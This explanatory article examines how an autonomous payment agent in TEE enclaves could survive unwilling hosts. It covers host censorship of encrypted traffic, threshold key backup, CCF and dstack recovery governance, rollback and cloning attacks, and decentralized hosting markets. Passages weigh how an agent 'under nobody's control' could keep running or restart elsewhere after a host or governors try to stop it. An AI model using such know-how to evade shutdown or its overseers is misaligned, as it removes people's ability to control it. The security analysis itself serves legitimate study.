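Yuhala, Göttel and colleagues (2025), in *On Real-Time Guarantees in Intel SGX and TDX*, studied industrial control programs, such as those for electricity grids, running on someone else's servers. They call strict timing guarantees "theoretically infeasible" under SGX or TDX because the host controls the scheduling. They then measured delays, assuming that the host might spy on its customers but wants to keep their programs running because its service contracts give it a strong incentive to do so.

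The tests measured how late a program woke when it was scheduled to wake at set times. In a TDX guest on an idle server, the average delay was 137 millionths of a second and the longest was 50 milliseconds. When other programs were competing for the server, the longest delay was just under a second. A delay that long would make some industrial controllers fail, but it makes no difference to an agent that makes one payment a day.

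SGX enclaves did much worse under heavy competition for memory. One wake-up came more than 18 minutes late, and in another set-up the program missed a wake-up altogether. Nobody was attacking these machines, so a customer whose agent wakes 18 minutes late can't tell from the delay alone whether the host was overloaded or delayed the agent on purpose.

A server would need its own trusted scheduler to firmly guarantee processor time. Asad and colleagues describe no mechanism in AMD's processors that would force the hypervisor to run a guest, and the lack of one is why guest-side liveness failed in the proof by Weerasena and colleagues. Yuhala and colleagues considered adding a layered scheduler like RT-TEE's to Intel machines. Its parts would have to run in enclaves, the machine would have to keep attesting them while they ran, and customers would have more code to trust. Yuhala and colleagues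 see fewer obstacles on newer ARM processors, which have secure timers that the normal world can't access.

None of these obstacles looks permanent, but a harder problem would remain even if a cloud provider installed such a scheduler. The existing systems are designed for an owner who wants the protected software to run and an attacker who has broken into the operating system. A drone's owner, for example, charges the battery, installs the software and wants the drone to fly. WashU's *Zhang lab takes on cyber-physical system hackers* (2022) quotes Chenyang Lu, one of RT-TEE's designers, as saying that its guarantees hold "even when the rest of the system is compromised". The Aion documentation likewise promises protection from a strong software adversary, and Habeeb and Chen exclude physical attacks. A hosting company that wants to stop an agent owns the machine, so it can do things that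 an intruder in the operating system cannot.

| Action against a program with a trusted scheduler | Intruder who controls the operating system | Unwilling owner of the server |
|---|---|---|
| Deny it processor time | Blocked: the trusted timer takes the processor back | Can switch off the power, or restart the server without the scheduler |
| Slow the processor | Blocked, if the trusted software also controls frequency and power | Can change firmware settings, or stop the fan until the chip slows itself down |
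| Cut its network | Possible, though the program keeps running | Can unplug the cable |
| Distort its clock | Blocked, if the hardware protects the clock | Can tamper with the quartz crystal that drives it |

The last row is more plausible than it sounds. Nasrullah and Anwar describe how an insider could point a laser at a machine's crystal to change the crystal's frequency without leaving a digital trace. An owner who only wants to stop the agent is unlikely to do this, because switching off the power is easier.

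A trusted scheduler would still be worth having on a rented server, because it would protect the agent from a hacker who took over the hypervisor and from an employee of the hosting company who could log in but not enter the building. It might be awkward for hosting companies to offer, because a company that can't stop a guest through software can't easily evict a customer who has stopped paying. The guarantee would probably have to expire on a fixed date.

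A guarantee of processor time would matter most where one company runs the hypervisor and another owns the hardware. The company running the hypervisor could no longer use software to starve the agent of processor time, but the hardware's owner could still turn off the power.

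## How a host can censor encrypted traffic, and how far it can be detected

A host can silence an agent while leaving it running by interfering with its messages. People outside may mistake the interference for a bad connection. Flashbots studied this problem for BuilderNet, a block-building network for Ethereum that it helped to set up. Ethereum adds a block of transactions to its ledger every 12 seconds. Companies called block builders choose and order the transactions, then bid in an auction to have their block accepted. Coin Metrics' *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* gives BuilderNet 26% of this market, second to Titan Builder's 47.6%.

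Flashbots, Beaverbuild and Nethermind ran BuilderNet when it opened in November 2024. According to its launch announcement, each company ran a copy of the same block builder in an enclave, so customers could send it encrypted transactions, and the copies shared the transactions they received with each other. By December 2026, BuilderNet had taken its builder nodes out of enclaves while it changed its security model, leaving only some supporting services inside. The analysis and measurements below date from 2025, when the nodes still ran in Intel TDX enclaves.

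### What the host sees of an encrypted message

When a BuilderNet node in the eastern United States sends a transaction to a node in western Europe, the program inside the enclave encrypts the transaction with TLS, the standard that also protects web pages. The guest's operating system cuts the result into packets and adds a TCP header and an IP header to each one. The TCP header holds port numbers, which identify the service at each end, and flags that open or close the connection. The IP header holds the addresses of the two machines. The guest then passes the packets to the host's network equipment, which sends them on.

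The headers stay readable because the network needs them to deliver the packets. *Network-level Censorship* describes what readable headers let the host do at each layer.

| Layer | What it carries | What the host can see |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The transaction | Nothing |
| Encryption (TLS) | The transaction in encrypted form | Its approximate length, and details of how the connection was set up, which can identify the software |
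| Transport (TCP or UDP) | Port numbers and, with TCP, flags | The likely type of service, and when a TCP connection opens and closes |
| Network (IP) | The two machines' addresses | Which machines are communicating |
| Link (such as Ethernet) | Packets on the host's own equipment | The number, size and timing of all packets |

A host can learn a good deal about encrypted traffic from its size and timing. *Introducing FlowProxy* describes a replay of recorded BuilderNet traffic in which half the bundles (groups of transactions that belong together) were under about 3 kilobytes, but the largest 1% were over 40. On a quiet connection, a host could tell a large bundle from a small one without decrypting either. If a transaction appeared in public just after a burst of packets left the enclave, the host could also guess that the burst contained it.

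An internet address can be enough to pick out a target. *Transport privacy exploration of the Validator-Relayer Builder API* describes an experiment by HOPR, a network privacy project, on a test copy of Ethereum. HOPR modified a relay, a middleman between block builders and the validators who propose blocks, to match each validator's public key to the internet address it registered from. The paper reports that this made validators vulnerable to attacks timed to disrupt their future blocks. HOPR had to modify a relay to collect the addresses, but a host already sees the address of every machine its guest contacts.

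### General and selective censorship

Flashbots distinguishes two kinds of censorship. In general censorship, the host completely blocks certain traffic to or from the enclave. In selective censorship, it drops or delays some messages and lets others pass. Flashbots says that no technical measure can prevent general censorship while the host controls the network connection, but that selective censorship can sometimes be detected and proved.

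Encryption prevents a host from searching BuilderNet's traffic for transactions involving a particular account and dropping only those. The host has to select what to block by connection instead. It can block a sender's network address, port 30303 (which Ethereum nodes normally use to connect to one another), or anything with the traffic pattern of an Ethereum node.

Blocking by connection is less precise, which protects a user whose transactions share a connection with thousands of others. To stop one transaction, the host has to stop everything on that connection, which loses the host business and is easier to notice. An agent that sends one payment a day to one payment network doesn't have this protection, because the host can block the network's address and stop every payment without affecting anything else the agent does.

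### Dropping, delaying and throttling

A host that drops a packet sends no error message, so the sender can't tell the drop from ordinary loss. TCP resends packets that the other side doesn't acknowledge, so the host has to keep dropping the copies until the sender gives up.

Delay can do the same damage and leave less evidence. In an example from Flashbots, the host delays a transaction so that it reaches the block builder in 850 milliseconds instead of the usual 5, after the builder has finished the block. The transaction may get into the next block, 12 seconds later, but a trade can lose its value in that time. Flashbots suggests that a host with its own trading business might delay competitors' transactions for this reason. The daily payment agent could tolerate the same delay unless it left the payment until the last second before midnight.

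Throttling, or limiting how much data can pass per second, mainly hurts programs that send a lot. In one of Jonas and Lorenzo's replays, a node's uploads averaged about 105 megabits per second and peaked at 930. A host that capped this node at 200 megabits per second would leave most of its traffic unaffected but delay the bursts, which probably come when the block builder is busiest. The cap would make no practical difference to a daily payment of a few hundred bytes.

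The host can also break connections with forged reset packets, redirect traffic to an address where nothing answers, or deliver packets in the wrong order. Reordering mostly affects UDP because, unlike TCP, it doesn't put packets back in sequence.

### Counting the losses

Suppose an agent sends 200 messages over a network that normally loses 1% of them. Two losses are expected. The Poisson model gives the probability of each number of losses when losses are rare and independent of one another. With an average of 2, the probability of 10 or more is

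P(X ≥ 10) = 1 − Σ e⁻² 2ᵏ / k!, summed over k = 0 to 9, ≈ 0.00005

or about once in 20,000 trials. If the recipient counts 10 missing messages, something abnormal has almost certainly happened. But the count doesn't reveal who caused it. The host could have dropped the messages, but so could an internet provider along the route, a faulty cable or an overloaded machine at the other end.

The test also misses a host that drops only a few messages of its choice. If the host drops three, the total lost will usually be about five, and will reach ten less than once in 200 times. The host can still block the day's payment by making it one of the three.

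*FlowProxy*, a late 2025 report from the infrastructure company Chainbound, shows how misleading such counts can be on a real network. Chainbound had rewritten the software that BuilderNet's nodes use to share transactions. Each time one node sent a bundle to another, the system recorded the bundle's size and when it left and arrived, so Chainbound could count the bundles that never arrived.

Ordinary network failures can look like selective censorship of one connection. During a short period of congestion, a Beaverbuild node in the eastern United States lost 21.92% of the bundles it sent to a Nethermind node in western Europe (7,857 of 35,848), but only one of the 141,534 it sent to a Nethermind node in its own region. Other senders lost about 0.01% of the bundles they sent to the European node. Chainbound traced the losses mainly to timeouts and full buffers. The nodes used HTTP/1.1, an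 old version of the web protocol that handles one request at a time on each connection and couldn't keep up.

Losses that come in bursts break the Poisson model's assumption of independence. If 40 of the agent's 200 messages happened to go out during congestion like this, the network would lose about nine of them and one or two of the other 160, so ten losses would not be unusual.

Jonas and Lorenzo had found another innocent cause a little earlier. The receiving server closed any connection that had been idle for 10 seconds, but the sender detected this only when it next tried to use the connection. When a burst of transactions arrived, the sender tried many dead connections at once, had to replace them all, and some requests timed out. The engineers fixed this by making the sender close idle connections slightly before the server did.

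Chainbound reduced the congestion losses by moving to HTTP/2, which carries many requests at once over one connection. On 14 November 2025, the link that had lost a fifth of its bundles lost 8 out of 10,069,603. Losses this rare make censorship much easier to detect. If losses are independent, a batch of 200 messages would lose any by chance only about once in 6,300 batches. Making the network more reliable may therefore help detect censorship more than a better statistical test would.

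Congestion also makes deliberate delay harder to detect. During the congestion, the median bundle on this link took about 40 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 1.9 seconds, so Flashbots' delay of 850 milliseconds would not have stood out. In a comparison of two full days before and after the upgrade, the time within which 99% of bundles arrived fell from 357 to 125 milliseconds, and the delay would have been obvious. Very short delays remain hard to measure because the nodes' clocks disagree. On one link, the median bundle seemed to arrive 7.7 milliseconds before it was sent.

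### Finding out who lost a message

The obvious remedy is to record each message at more than one point along its route. *BEAT* (2021), a proposal for companies that share mobile-network equipment, describes the dispute such records are meant to settle. The owner of a device can drop a packet and claim that it got lost in the network. The claim is hard to refute because the internet doesn't guarantee delivery. BEAT puts the recording software in an enclave next to the device so that the owner can't alter what it records.

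An enclave on a rented server could keep a similar record by signing a list of the messages it has handed to the host. If the list includes a payment that never reached its recipient, the payment was lost somewhere between the enclave and the recipient. A witness just outside the host's network could narrow this down, since any listed message the witness never saw must have disappeared on the host's side. The witness would have to see all the traffic leaving the host, though, and the people relying on it would have to trust it. The recipient would also need to get the signed list by a route the host hasn't blocked.

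*Rorqual* (2024) describes a protocol in which several peers, each with an enclave, broadcast messages to one another. If a peer drops the protocol's messages, the others eventually detect this and can identify which peer did it. This helps a group exclude an unreliable member. A customer who wants compensation from a hosting company may need more, such as evidence that the company, rather than its internet provider, dropped the messages.

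Nillion, a company that runs a network for private computing, already uses outside witnesses called Blacklight nodes. According to its documentation, anyone can run a node after depositing a minimum amount of the company's cryptocurrency. The nodes fetch attestation reports from an enclave's operator, check them and must agree on the result to earn a reward. These checks can show that an enclave is running the right program and can be reached, though the witnesses must be paid. But a host that recognises the witnesses' requests can let them through and block the agent's payments.

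In a rollup, a faster network built on top of Ethereum, a machine called the sequencer collects transactions from users and puts them into blocks. *Where to Place Your TEE?*, a 2025 paper on censorship in rollups, proves that if a transaction is still missing many blocks after a user submits it, an observer can't be certain the sequencer censored it unless they can see the list of transactions waiting at the sequencer. The public ledger shows only that the transaction is missing, though censorship becomes a more likely explanation the longer it stays missing.

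The paper also shows that nobody can censor a transaction once it is on a waiting list inside an enclave, provided nothing interfered with it on the way there. However, the enclave's host can drop the transaction before the enclave receives it, which leaves the enclave with no record of it.

### Whether network measures can help

Developers disagreed about this in the replies to Flashbots' post. One, who was working on the same problem, called network-level measures a dead end because they leave the underlying problem unsolved. They wanted many independent parties to check whether a system was available, and a social arrangement for acting on the findings. Another developer argued that it would already be good progress to force a host to choose between blocking everything and blocking nothing, and to make its interference visible, and suggested dummy traffic, regular signals that the system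 is still running, and networks that hide who is sending. The first developer accepted the correction and wrote that such measures could be really useful when combined with others.

By the end, both accepted that network measures can't keep a program online if its host refuses. The second reply also conceded that forcing a host to block everything or nothing might not be enough where other people need data held by the enclave, such as the accounts of an exchange. The measures therefore help an agent whose host wants to keep it running and paying rent while blocking certain payments, but not one whose host wants it to fail, because that host can block everything.

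**Signals of life** need the fewest resources of any measure. The agent sends a signed message every minute, and a listener raises the alarm after three in a row fail to arrive. If the network loses 1% of messages independently, a false alarm happens about once every two years, while a real shutdown shows up within three or four minutes. The listener can't tell whether the host paused the agent or cut its connection, or whether the program crashed. A host could also let the signals through but drop a payment, so the agent can include in each signal the number of payments it has made. A recipient who has received 211 payments and gets a signal with the number 212 knows that one is missing. The host could hide this only by dropping the signals as well, which would set off the alarm.

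**Dummy traffic** makes it harder for the host to choose which messages to drop. *SGX-LKL* (2019) describes a system that sends packets from an enclave at a constant rate, all padded to the same size, and adds dummies when there aren't enough real ones. The host then can't tell from size or timing when the agent is sending something important. At one 1,500-byte packet a second, an agent would send about 130 megabytes a day, even if it had only one payment to make. Padding doesn't hide addresses, so the agent would also need a separate stream for each destination or a trusted intermediary to forward everything. And if the host knows that the payment is due by midnight, it can cut the stream before the agent pays and restore it after the deadline.

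**Several network paths** let an agent route around a censor in the middle of the internet, but they help little against the host, because every path out of the enclave starts on the host's equipment. BuilderNet addresses this by using several machines. A Flashbots forum reply in *Questions about BuilderNet Block‑Building, Refund Rule, and TEE Guarantees* confirms that the nodes share every transaction with all the others, so if one leaves it out, another can still include it in a block. Operators can also set different policies on which accounts to exclude. Sharing every transaction creates the traffic that overwhelmed BuilderNet's connections in Chainbound's measurements. If the first node never receives a transaction, the user has to send it to a second one.

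**Mixing networks** hide a message's destination. They pass messages through several machines that delay and shuffle them, so an observer can't match incoming messages to outgoing ones. The host sees only the first machine's address, so it can't block payments to one recipient, but it can block the mixing network. Another reply to the Flashbots post pointed out that the privacy network has to resist censorship too.

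The usual drawback of anonymity networks is delay. *An Anonymous Overlay Routing Protocol for Uplink-Intensive Applications* (2022) cites a mixing network whose makers reported a delay of about 37 seconds, longer than three Ethereum blocks take. That would be too slow for most trading but fine for a daily payment. Tor, the best-known anonymity network, is faster but offers weak protection against someone who can watch the traffic at both ends.

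In early 2026 Flashbots' *Network Anonymized Mempools* proposed Flashnet, a design that aims for strong anonymity with less delay. Each participant writes a message in a random place in a list, then splits the list into random-looking shares for different servers. Suppose Ann's list is (0, 7, 0) and Ben's is (0, 0, 4). Ann sends (3, 2, 9) to one server and (−3, 5, −9) to another, and Ben sends (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 3). The first server adds its shares to get (4, 3, 10), and the second gets (−4, 4, −6). Adding these totals gives (0, 7, 4), which contains both messages but doesn't reveal who wrote which. The real protocol also has to handle two people choosing the same place and participants filling the whole list with nonsense.

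People with nothing to send must also take part, since otherwise joining would reveal that someone is sending something. *Anonymous broadcast with auction-based scheduling*, a follow-up post from March 2026, calls this cover traffic essential and describes the code as a playful prototype, with cryptography the developer wrote by hand to learn how it works. The prototype builds on an older design, ZIPNet, which stops working if one server goes offline, so a host that ran one of ZIPNet's servers could silence everyone using it. Flashbots intends Flashnet to keep working when some servers fail, provided at least half are honest.

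### Reputation

None of these measures forces a host to deliver a message, so Flashbots also suggests economic and social ones, including reputation systems. Customers could publish records of lost and delayed messages, and others could avoid the hosts with the worst records. *Where to Place Your TEE?* adds that penalties should depend on what the host censored, since excluding a vote is more serious than delaying a currency exchange. Counting lost messages isn't enough, as the paper's voting example shows. A censor can nullify a vote without dropping it, by moving it one place down the queue to just after the transaction that closes the poll.

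Publishing records costs little, but a reputation system can hurt the wrong company. Customers who saw that one link had lost 21.92% of its bundles might have blamed Nethermind, Beaverbuild or the cloud provider, when the cause was an outdated protocol. They would have to compare many messages over a long period to avoid this mistake, and a host could still block a single important payment without changing its average much. Reputation also deters only a host that expects to lose more in future business than it gains from blocking the payment.

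## Backing up keys and memory across several enclaves

A host does limited harm by blocking a payment if the agent can pay the next day, but it can do permanent harm by shutting down the agent's machine, because the only copy of the agent's wallet key may be there. Services that run in enclaves address this by storing the key, or parts of it, in several places. The agent then depends on whoever runs those places and whoever decides when to return the key.

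### How a key can die with its machine

An SGX enclave loses all its contents when its program exits or the computer goes to sleep, according to Intel's *Video Series*. To keep anything, the program has to store it on a disk that the host controls, so it first encrypts the data, a step Intel calls sealing.

The processor computes an enclave's sealing key from the enclave's identity and a secret value in the processor's fuses. According to Intel (2016), this value is set at the factory and unique to each processor, and Intel doesn't know it. A restarted program can therefore get the same key, but only on the same processor. Sharemind's *Recovery From Backup*, part of the manual for a server program that runs in SGX, warns that the sealed data is lost if the processor breaks.

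The developer chooses which identity goes into the sealing key. If the key depends on the fingerprint of the exact program, even a corrected version can't open the old data. If it depends on the developer's signing identity, any program the developer signs can open the data on that machine. This allows updates, but it would also let the developer sign a program that prints out the wallet's key.

Version 1.5 of Intel's TDX has no built-in sealing. Cocoon's *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)* describes a workaround in which an SGX enclave on the host's server gives the virtual machine a key that survives a restart. That key is tied to the server's hardware too, so the host can still make the agent's data permanently unreadable by scrapping the server, even if somebody else has a copy of the encrypted disk.

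A backup has to exist before the machine fails. EdgelessDB, a database made by Edgeless Systems, seals its master key to one processor, so an owner who wants to move the database to another host must have defined a recovery key in advance. This suits a company's database, but if an agent's makers promise that no human holds its keys, a recovery key held by a person would break that promise.

### Copies, shares and key services

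One remedy that needs no human is to give the same key to several enclaves on different servers. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes how to do this safely. The first enclave generates the key at random and checks the other enclaves' attestations before sending them copies. The key survives as long as one enclave does, but an attacker who breaks into any of them gets it.

A threshold scheme avoids this weakness by splitting the key into n shares, so that any t of them recover it and fewer reveal nothing. Zhou and colleagues use Shamir's secret sharing, the best-known scheme. Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The computer picks a curve with random values for a and b:

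f(x) = 5 + ax + bx²

If a is 2 and b is 1, the five holders receive f(1) to f(5), which are 8, 13, 20, 29 and 40. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out f(0), which is the secret. The first three would calculate

f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 24 − 39 + 20 = 5

The first two holders on their own can get only as far as f(0) = f(3) − 15. The third share could be anything, so the secret could be too. (Real systems replace ordinary numbers with remainders after division by a large prime, because otherwise the size of a share would give a hint.)

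A key service saves each agent from arranging its own backup. It is a separate program, usually in an enclave itself, that releases keys only to enclaves whose attestation it accepts. In Zhou and colleagues' system, dstack, the key service holds one root key and computes each application's key from the root key and the application's identity. An application therefore gets the same key on any server, and nobody has to store it. The root key still needs a backup, either as full copies or as shares. It is also a better target than any single agent's key, because a thief could use it to compute the keys of every application that uses the service.

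### Loss, theft and refusal

The choice between copies and shares is a trade-off between losing the key and having it stolen. Suppose each of five hosts has a 5% chance of losing what it holds and a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If p is the chance that something happens to one host, the chance that it happens to at least m of the five is

P(m or more) = Σ C(5, j) pʲ (1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ, summed over j = m to 5

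where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j hosts out of five. With three-of-five shares, the key is lost if three or more hosts lose their shares, and a thief can rebuild it if three or more leak theirs.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft | Holders who must refuse to block recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 1% | 1 |
| Five full copies | 0.00003% | 4.9% | 5 |
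| Shares, any two of five | 0.003% | 0.1% | 4 |
| Shares, any three of five | 0.12% | 0.001% | 3 |
| Shares, any four of five | 2.3% | 0.000005% | 2 |
| Shares, all five needed | 23% | 0.00000001% | 1 |

Five full copies almost rule out loss but make theft about five times as likely as with one copy. Compared with a single copy, three-of-five shares make loss about 43 times less likely and theft about 1,000 times less likely.

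The last column matters most for an agent that is supposed to be under nobody's control. With three-of-five shares, any three holders can block recovery by withholding their shares, because the other two don't have enough. In general, if recovery requires t of n shares, any n − t + 1 holders can block it. They don't have to break into anything or even coordinate.

The same formula would give a poor estimate of the chance of refusal, because refusals are unlikely to be independent. A court order or a public scandal could lead all five holders to refuse in the same week. Thefts may not be independent either. If all five shares sat in enclaves of one type, and there were a 0.5% chance of a flaw that exposed every enclave of that type, the chance of theft would be about 0.5% instead of 0.001%.

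The messaging app Signal guards against such a flaw by using three types of enclave to back up its users' keys. In *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, Connell, Fang and colleagues describe how Signal splits each key between Intel SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP in Google's cloud and Amazon's Nitro in its own cloud. Recovery needs all three parts, so an attacker has to break all three types of enclave, but any one of the cloud providers can block recovery by shutting down its part. Each cloud keeps several copies of its part to make accidental loss less likely.

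Signal deliberately put security ahead of availability. It can do this because most users still have the secret on their phones and can make a new backup if the old one fails. An agent that has lost its only machine has no such copy to make a new backup from.

Another precaution is to keep a reserve set of key shares. Turnkey is a company that keeps customers' keys in enclaves. Its *Disaster recovery* describes how it splits its own master keys among the members of a group and stores a second set of shares offline in several places, in case every member loses theirs. A reserve like this could also be used if members refused to provide their shares, but only if other people controlled it.

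### Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is software for services that several organisations govern together without fully trusting one another. A group of banks could use it to keep a shared record of accounts. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes how CCF runs the same program in several enclaves, called nodes, which all keep a ledger of the service's transactions. One node, the primary, handles changes and copies them to the rest. A change is final once a majority of nodes have it, so a service with five nodes survives the failure of two. Operators run the nodes, but the members of the consortium govern the service by voting.

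CCF encrypts the private part of the ledger with a key called the ledger secret. According to Microsoft's documentation, the ledger also contains a backup of this key, encrypted with a second key. CCF splits the second key into n shares, one for each member who takes part in recovery, and any k of them can rebuild it. It encrypts each share so that only its holder can read it, then writes the shares to the ledger too. Anyone can keep a copy of the ledger, but no member can decrypt the private part alone unless k is 1.

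Suppose the payment agent runs on CCF with five nodes, and three of them go down for good. The remaining two can't form a majority, so the service stops. Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* gives the operators' part of the procedure and Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares* gives the members':

1. The operators make sure that the service won't recover by itself, and copy all the ledgers they can find.
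2. If they don't know which node was the last primary, they start a new node in recovery mode for each ledger and compare how far the ledgers go. In Microsoft's example, one ends at entry 243 and the other at 203, so the operators keep the first. The new nodes can read only the public entries so far.
3. A member proposes opening the recovered service, and the members vote. The proposal names the certificates of both the old service and the new one, so that nobody restores the wrong ledger by mistake.
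4. Members fetch their encrypted shares from the ledger, decrypt them with their own private keys and submit them. They don't have to be the same members who voted for the recovery.
5. Once k shares have arrived, the enclave rebuilds the second key, unlocks the ledger secret and decrypts the private entries. The service accepts no new transactions until enough nodes have finished.
6. The operators distribute the new service's certificate to its users.

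The new certificate is necessary because the old service's private key existed only in the nodes' memory, and recovery doesn't restore it. An agent that used this key for its wallet would lose its money. An agent should instead keep its wallet's key in the private part of the ledger, which recovery restores.

Operators, voting members and holders of recovery shares can each refuse to take part in a recovery. According to Microsoft's *Ledger and Snapshots*, operators manage the ledger files, so they can decline to hand them over. They can also decline to start new nodes. Recovery needs only one surviving copy of the ledger, so a single unwilling operator can't block it if another has a copy and a server. The default rules require a strict majority of members to approve the recovery, so three out of five can block it by not voting for it. If each of those five members holds a share and recovery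 needs three shares, any three can also block it by withholding theirs, even after voting for it.

The members' shares also create a risk of theft. Any k members with a copy of the ledger could combine their shares outside an enclave and read the agent's private data, including the wallet's key.

Howard and colleagues assume that operators won't deliberately attack the service's availability. CCF's five nodes protect an agent from a hostile operator only if that operator runs no more than two of them. Microsoft is withdrawing its managed CCF product on Azure, its cloud, and recommends Azure confidential ledger instead, which it copies automatically between paired regions. The second region helps if a data centre burns down, but it doesn't protect an agent from Microsoft, which runs both regions.

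### Phala's dstack-cloud

Phala, the company behind dstack, also has a version called dstack-cloud, which runs programs in confidential virtual machines on Google's cloud and in Nitro enclaves on Amazon's. According to Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery*, when a machine starts on Google's cloud, it gets an attestation from its hardware and opens an encrypted connection to the key service. The machine and the key service check each other's attestations. The key service then compares the program's fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If it finds a match, it computes the program's key and sends it.

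The list can be stored in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that anyone can inspect. If a host shuts down the payment agent, someone with a copy of its encrypted disk can start the same agent program on another server, and the agent gets its key back without a new vote.

Changing the list requires a vote. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations, with at least two thirds of them approving each change. In its example, four of six signers must approve, so any three can block a change by not signing. Phala's *Governance Operations* advises signers who disagree with a proposal not to sign it and to tell the others why.

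The recommended set-up also delays every approved change by 24 to 72 hours, so that outsiders have time to see what the signers are doing and react. The signers can't skip the delay even in an emergency, so a program with a known flaw can go on receiving keys for up to three days after they vote to remove it. The delay can also hurt an honest agent. If a bug crashes the payment agent, the corrected version will have a new fingerprint, which four signers have to approve. A 48-hour delay after that means at least two missed payments.

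Signers who want to end the agent can remove its program from the list, again with four signatures and a delay. The key service then stops releasing the key, but a running agent keeps the key it already has and could carry on until its next restart. Four signers could also approve a program that receives the agent's keys and passes them on, which would be worse than stopping the agent.

All this depends on the customer having set up the signers and the delay. Phala's governance page describes both as optional, although Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* treats them as part of the system's protection. The simplest arrangement in Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* is meant for development and testing, and lets one administrator change the list alone and immediately. Anyone relying on an agent should therefore check the blockchain's public record of who owns the agent's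 contract.

Whoever hosts the key service also has power over the agents that use it. According to the threat model, the root key is a single point of trust for now. Phala plans to split it among several machines in dstack-cloud. Until then, shutting down the key service would keep every agent that uses it from restarting, and if the root key had no other copy, the agents' keys would be lost. The key service also needs more outside scrutiny. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* did not examine some of its workings and recommends a further audit.

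A related product, Phala Cloud, gives the contract's owner a stronger veto. Phala explains that its contracts list approved machines as well as approved programs. When an agent moves to a new server, the key service will not release the key until the owner adds that server to the list, unless the owner has already allowed all machines. The owner can therefore prevent an agent's recovery by not adding the new server, even if the agent is unchanged.

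### Old states and duplicate agents

A host can attack an agent by restarting it from an old backup, which is called rollback. Suppose the payment agent saves its records to disk after each payment. If the host shuts it down after a payment on Friday and restarts it with Thursday's copy of the disk, the agent finds no record of Friday's payment and pays again. By repeating this, the host could empty the wallet without ever seeing its key. Encryption doesn't prevent rollback, because Thursday's data is genuine. According to *Chimera* (2026), enclaves still have no built-in guarantee against it.

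The usual defence is a counter that can only go up. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Whenever the program saves its state, it takes a fingerprint of the data, combines it with the counter's current value and signs the result. After a restart, it accepts a saved state only if its number matches the counter's. If the counter is at 212, the program rejects Thursday's state, which has the number 211.

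The first SGX processors had counters like this, but TDX and AMD's SEV don't, so a program has to use a separate security chip or a counter service. An agent that has to move because its server is gone can't use a chip in that server, so it needs a counter somewhere else. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) describes a service for this purpose, a ledger that programs can add to but not erase. Several enclaves keep copies of the ledger, and it stays available if a minority of them fail.

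A counter also makes it easier for a host to end the agent. If the host deletes Friday's state, an agent without a counter can resume from Thursday's, but an agent with one will reject it. Going back to an old state can also be legitimate, such as after a faulty update. Burke and colleagues' system, Rebound, allows this when an authorised person requests it, and records the request in a log that nobody can secretly alter. But this gives somebody the power to decide whether the agent may return to an old state, and which one.

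A host can also start two copies of the agent from the same, latest state. Both read the counter as 212, the expected value, so both make the payment. In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) examined 72 applications and found 14 vulnerable to harmful duplication. Three of the 14 had counters that protected them from rollback. The same group had earlier built CloneBuster, which lets an enclave detect a duplicate from how they compete for the processor's cache, but only if both are on the same machine.

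With SGX sealing, any duplicates of the agent that need the sealed data must run on the processor that sealed it. A key service removes that limit by giving the same key to the same program on any approved server, which makes the agent easier to recover but also easier to duplicate.

An outside counter can prevent the double payment if the agent advances the counter before it pays. The first copy asks the counter service to move the counter from 212 to 213, and the service does so. The second copy makes the same request, but the counter is already at 213, so the service rejects it and the copy doesn't pay. If the copies paid first and updated the counter afterwards, both payments would go out. The agent might still crash between advancing the counter and paying. After restarting, it would have to check the payment network's records and make sure the host wasn't showing it old ones.

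Briongos and colleagues conclude that a complete defence needs a trusted third party, either single or distributed, which they say is hard to find. CCF has its nodes check one another. In a network of five nodes, a transaction needs approval from a majority of three, so two separate groups can't approve conflicting transactions. A node that had been rolled back could vote twice, supplying the sixth vote that two majorities would need. CCF therefore never lets a crashed node resume from its disk. The node has to rejoin with a new identity and catch up from the others.

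This protection does not hold in a disaster recovery, because the best surviving ledger may lack the latest transactions. Users can tell from the new certificate that transactions may have been lost. When the payment agent sees the new certificate, it should check whether Friday's payment went out before making it again.

### Who can end an agent that has a backup

With a backup, the host can no longer destroy the agent by itself. It can still stop its machine at any time, but the agent can restart elsewhere if the key is available there. Whoever governs the key now holds part of the power to stop the agent. In CCF, that is the members, and in dstack-cloud, it is the signers or a single administrator. If the agent also relies on an outside counter, that counter's operators can stall the agent by not responding.

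## Hosting markets: replacing one host with many

An agent whose wallet key survives elsewhere still needs somebody to rent it a new server. Hosting markets offer it many possible hosts. Independent owners register their machines, and a shared protocol matches owners with customers, checks the service and handles the payments. If one owner switches the agent off, another can host it.

Akash, for example, runs as an auction on a blockchain. A customer publishes an order for a machine, owners bid to supply one, and the winning bid becomes a lease. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation* describes how the customer's deposit pays the owner for as long as the lease lasts. If the deposit runs out, the lease closes, so an agent that pays its own rent has to keep topping up the deposit.

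### How Targon runs programs on strangers' machines

Manifold Labs runs a market called Targon without vetting or even identifying the people who supply its hardware. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Manifold Labs and Intel try to make this safe. The owner of each machine also runs its hypervisor, so each machine's host is a single party.

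1. The owner asks Targon's Image Gateway for a virtual machine. The gateway copies a standard Ubuntu system, encrypts the copy with a new random key and works out the fingerprint that the machine should report when it starts. It stores the key and the fingerprint in a key service.
2. The owner downloads the encrypted image and starts it. Before the main operating system loads, a small program sends an attestation to the key service, which passes it to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's online verification service.
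3. If Intel confirms the attestation and the fingerprint matches, the key service releases the disk key in a form that only this virtual machine can use. Otherwise the start-up halts and the disk stays encrypted.
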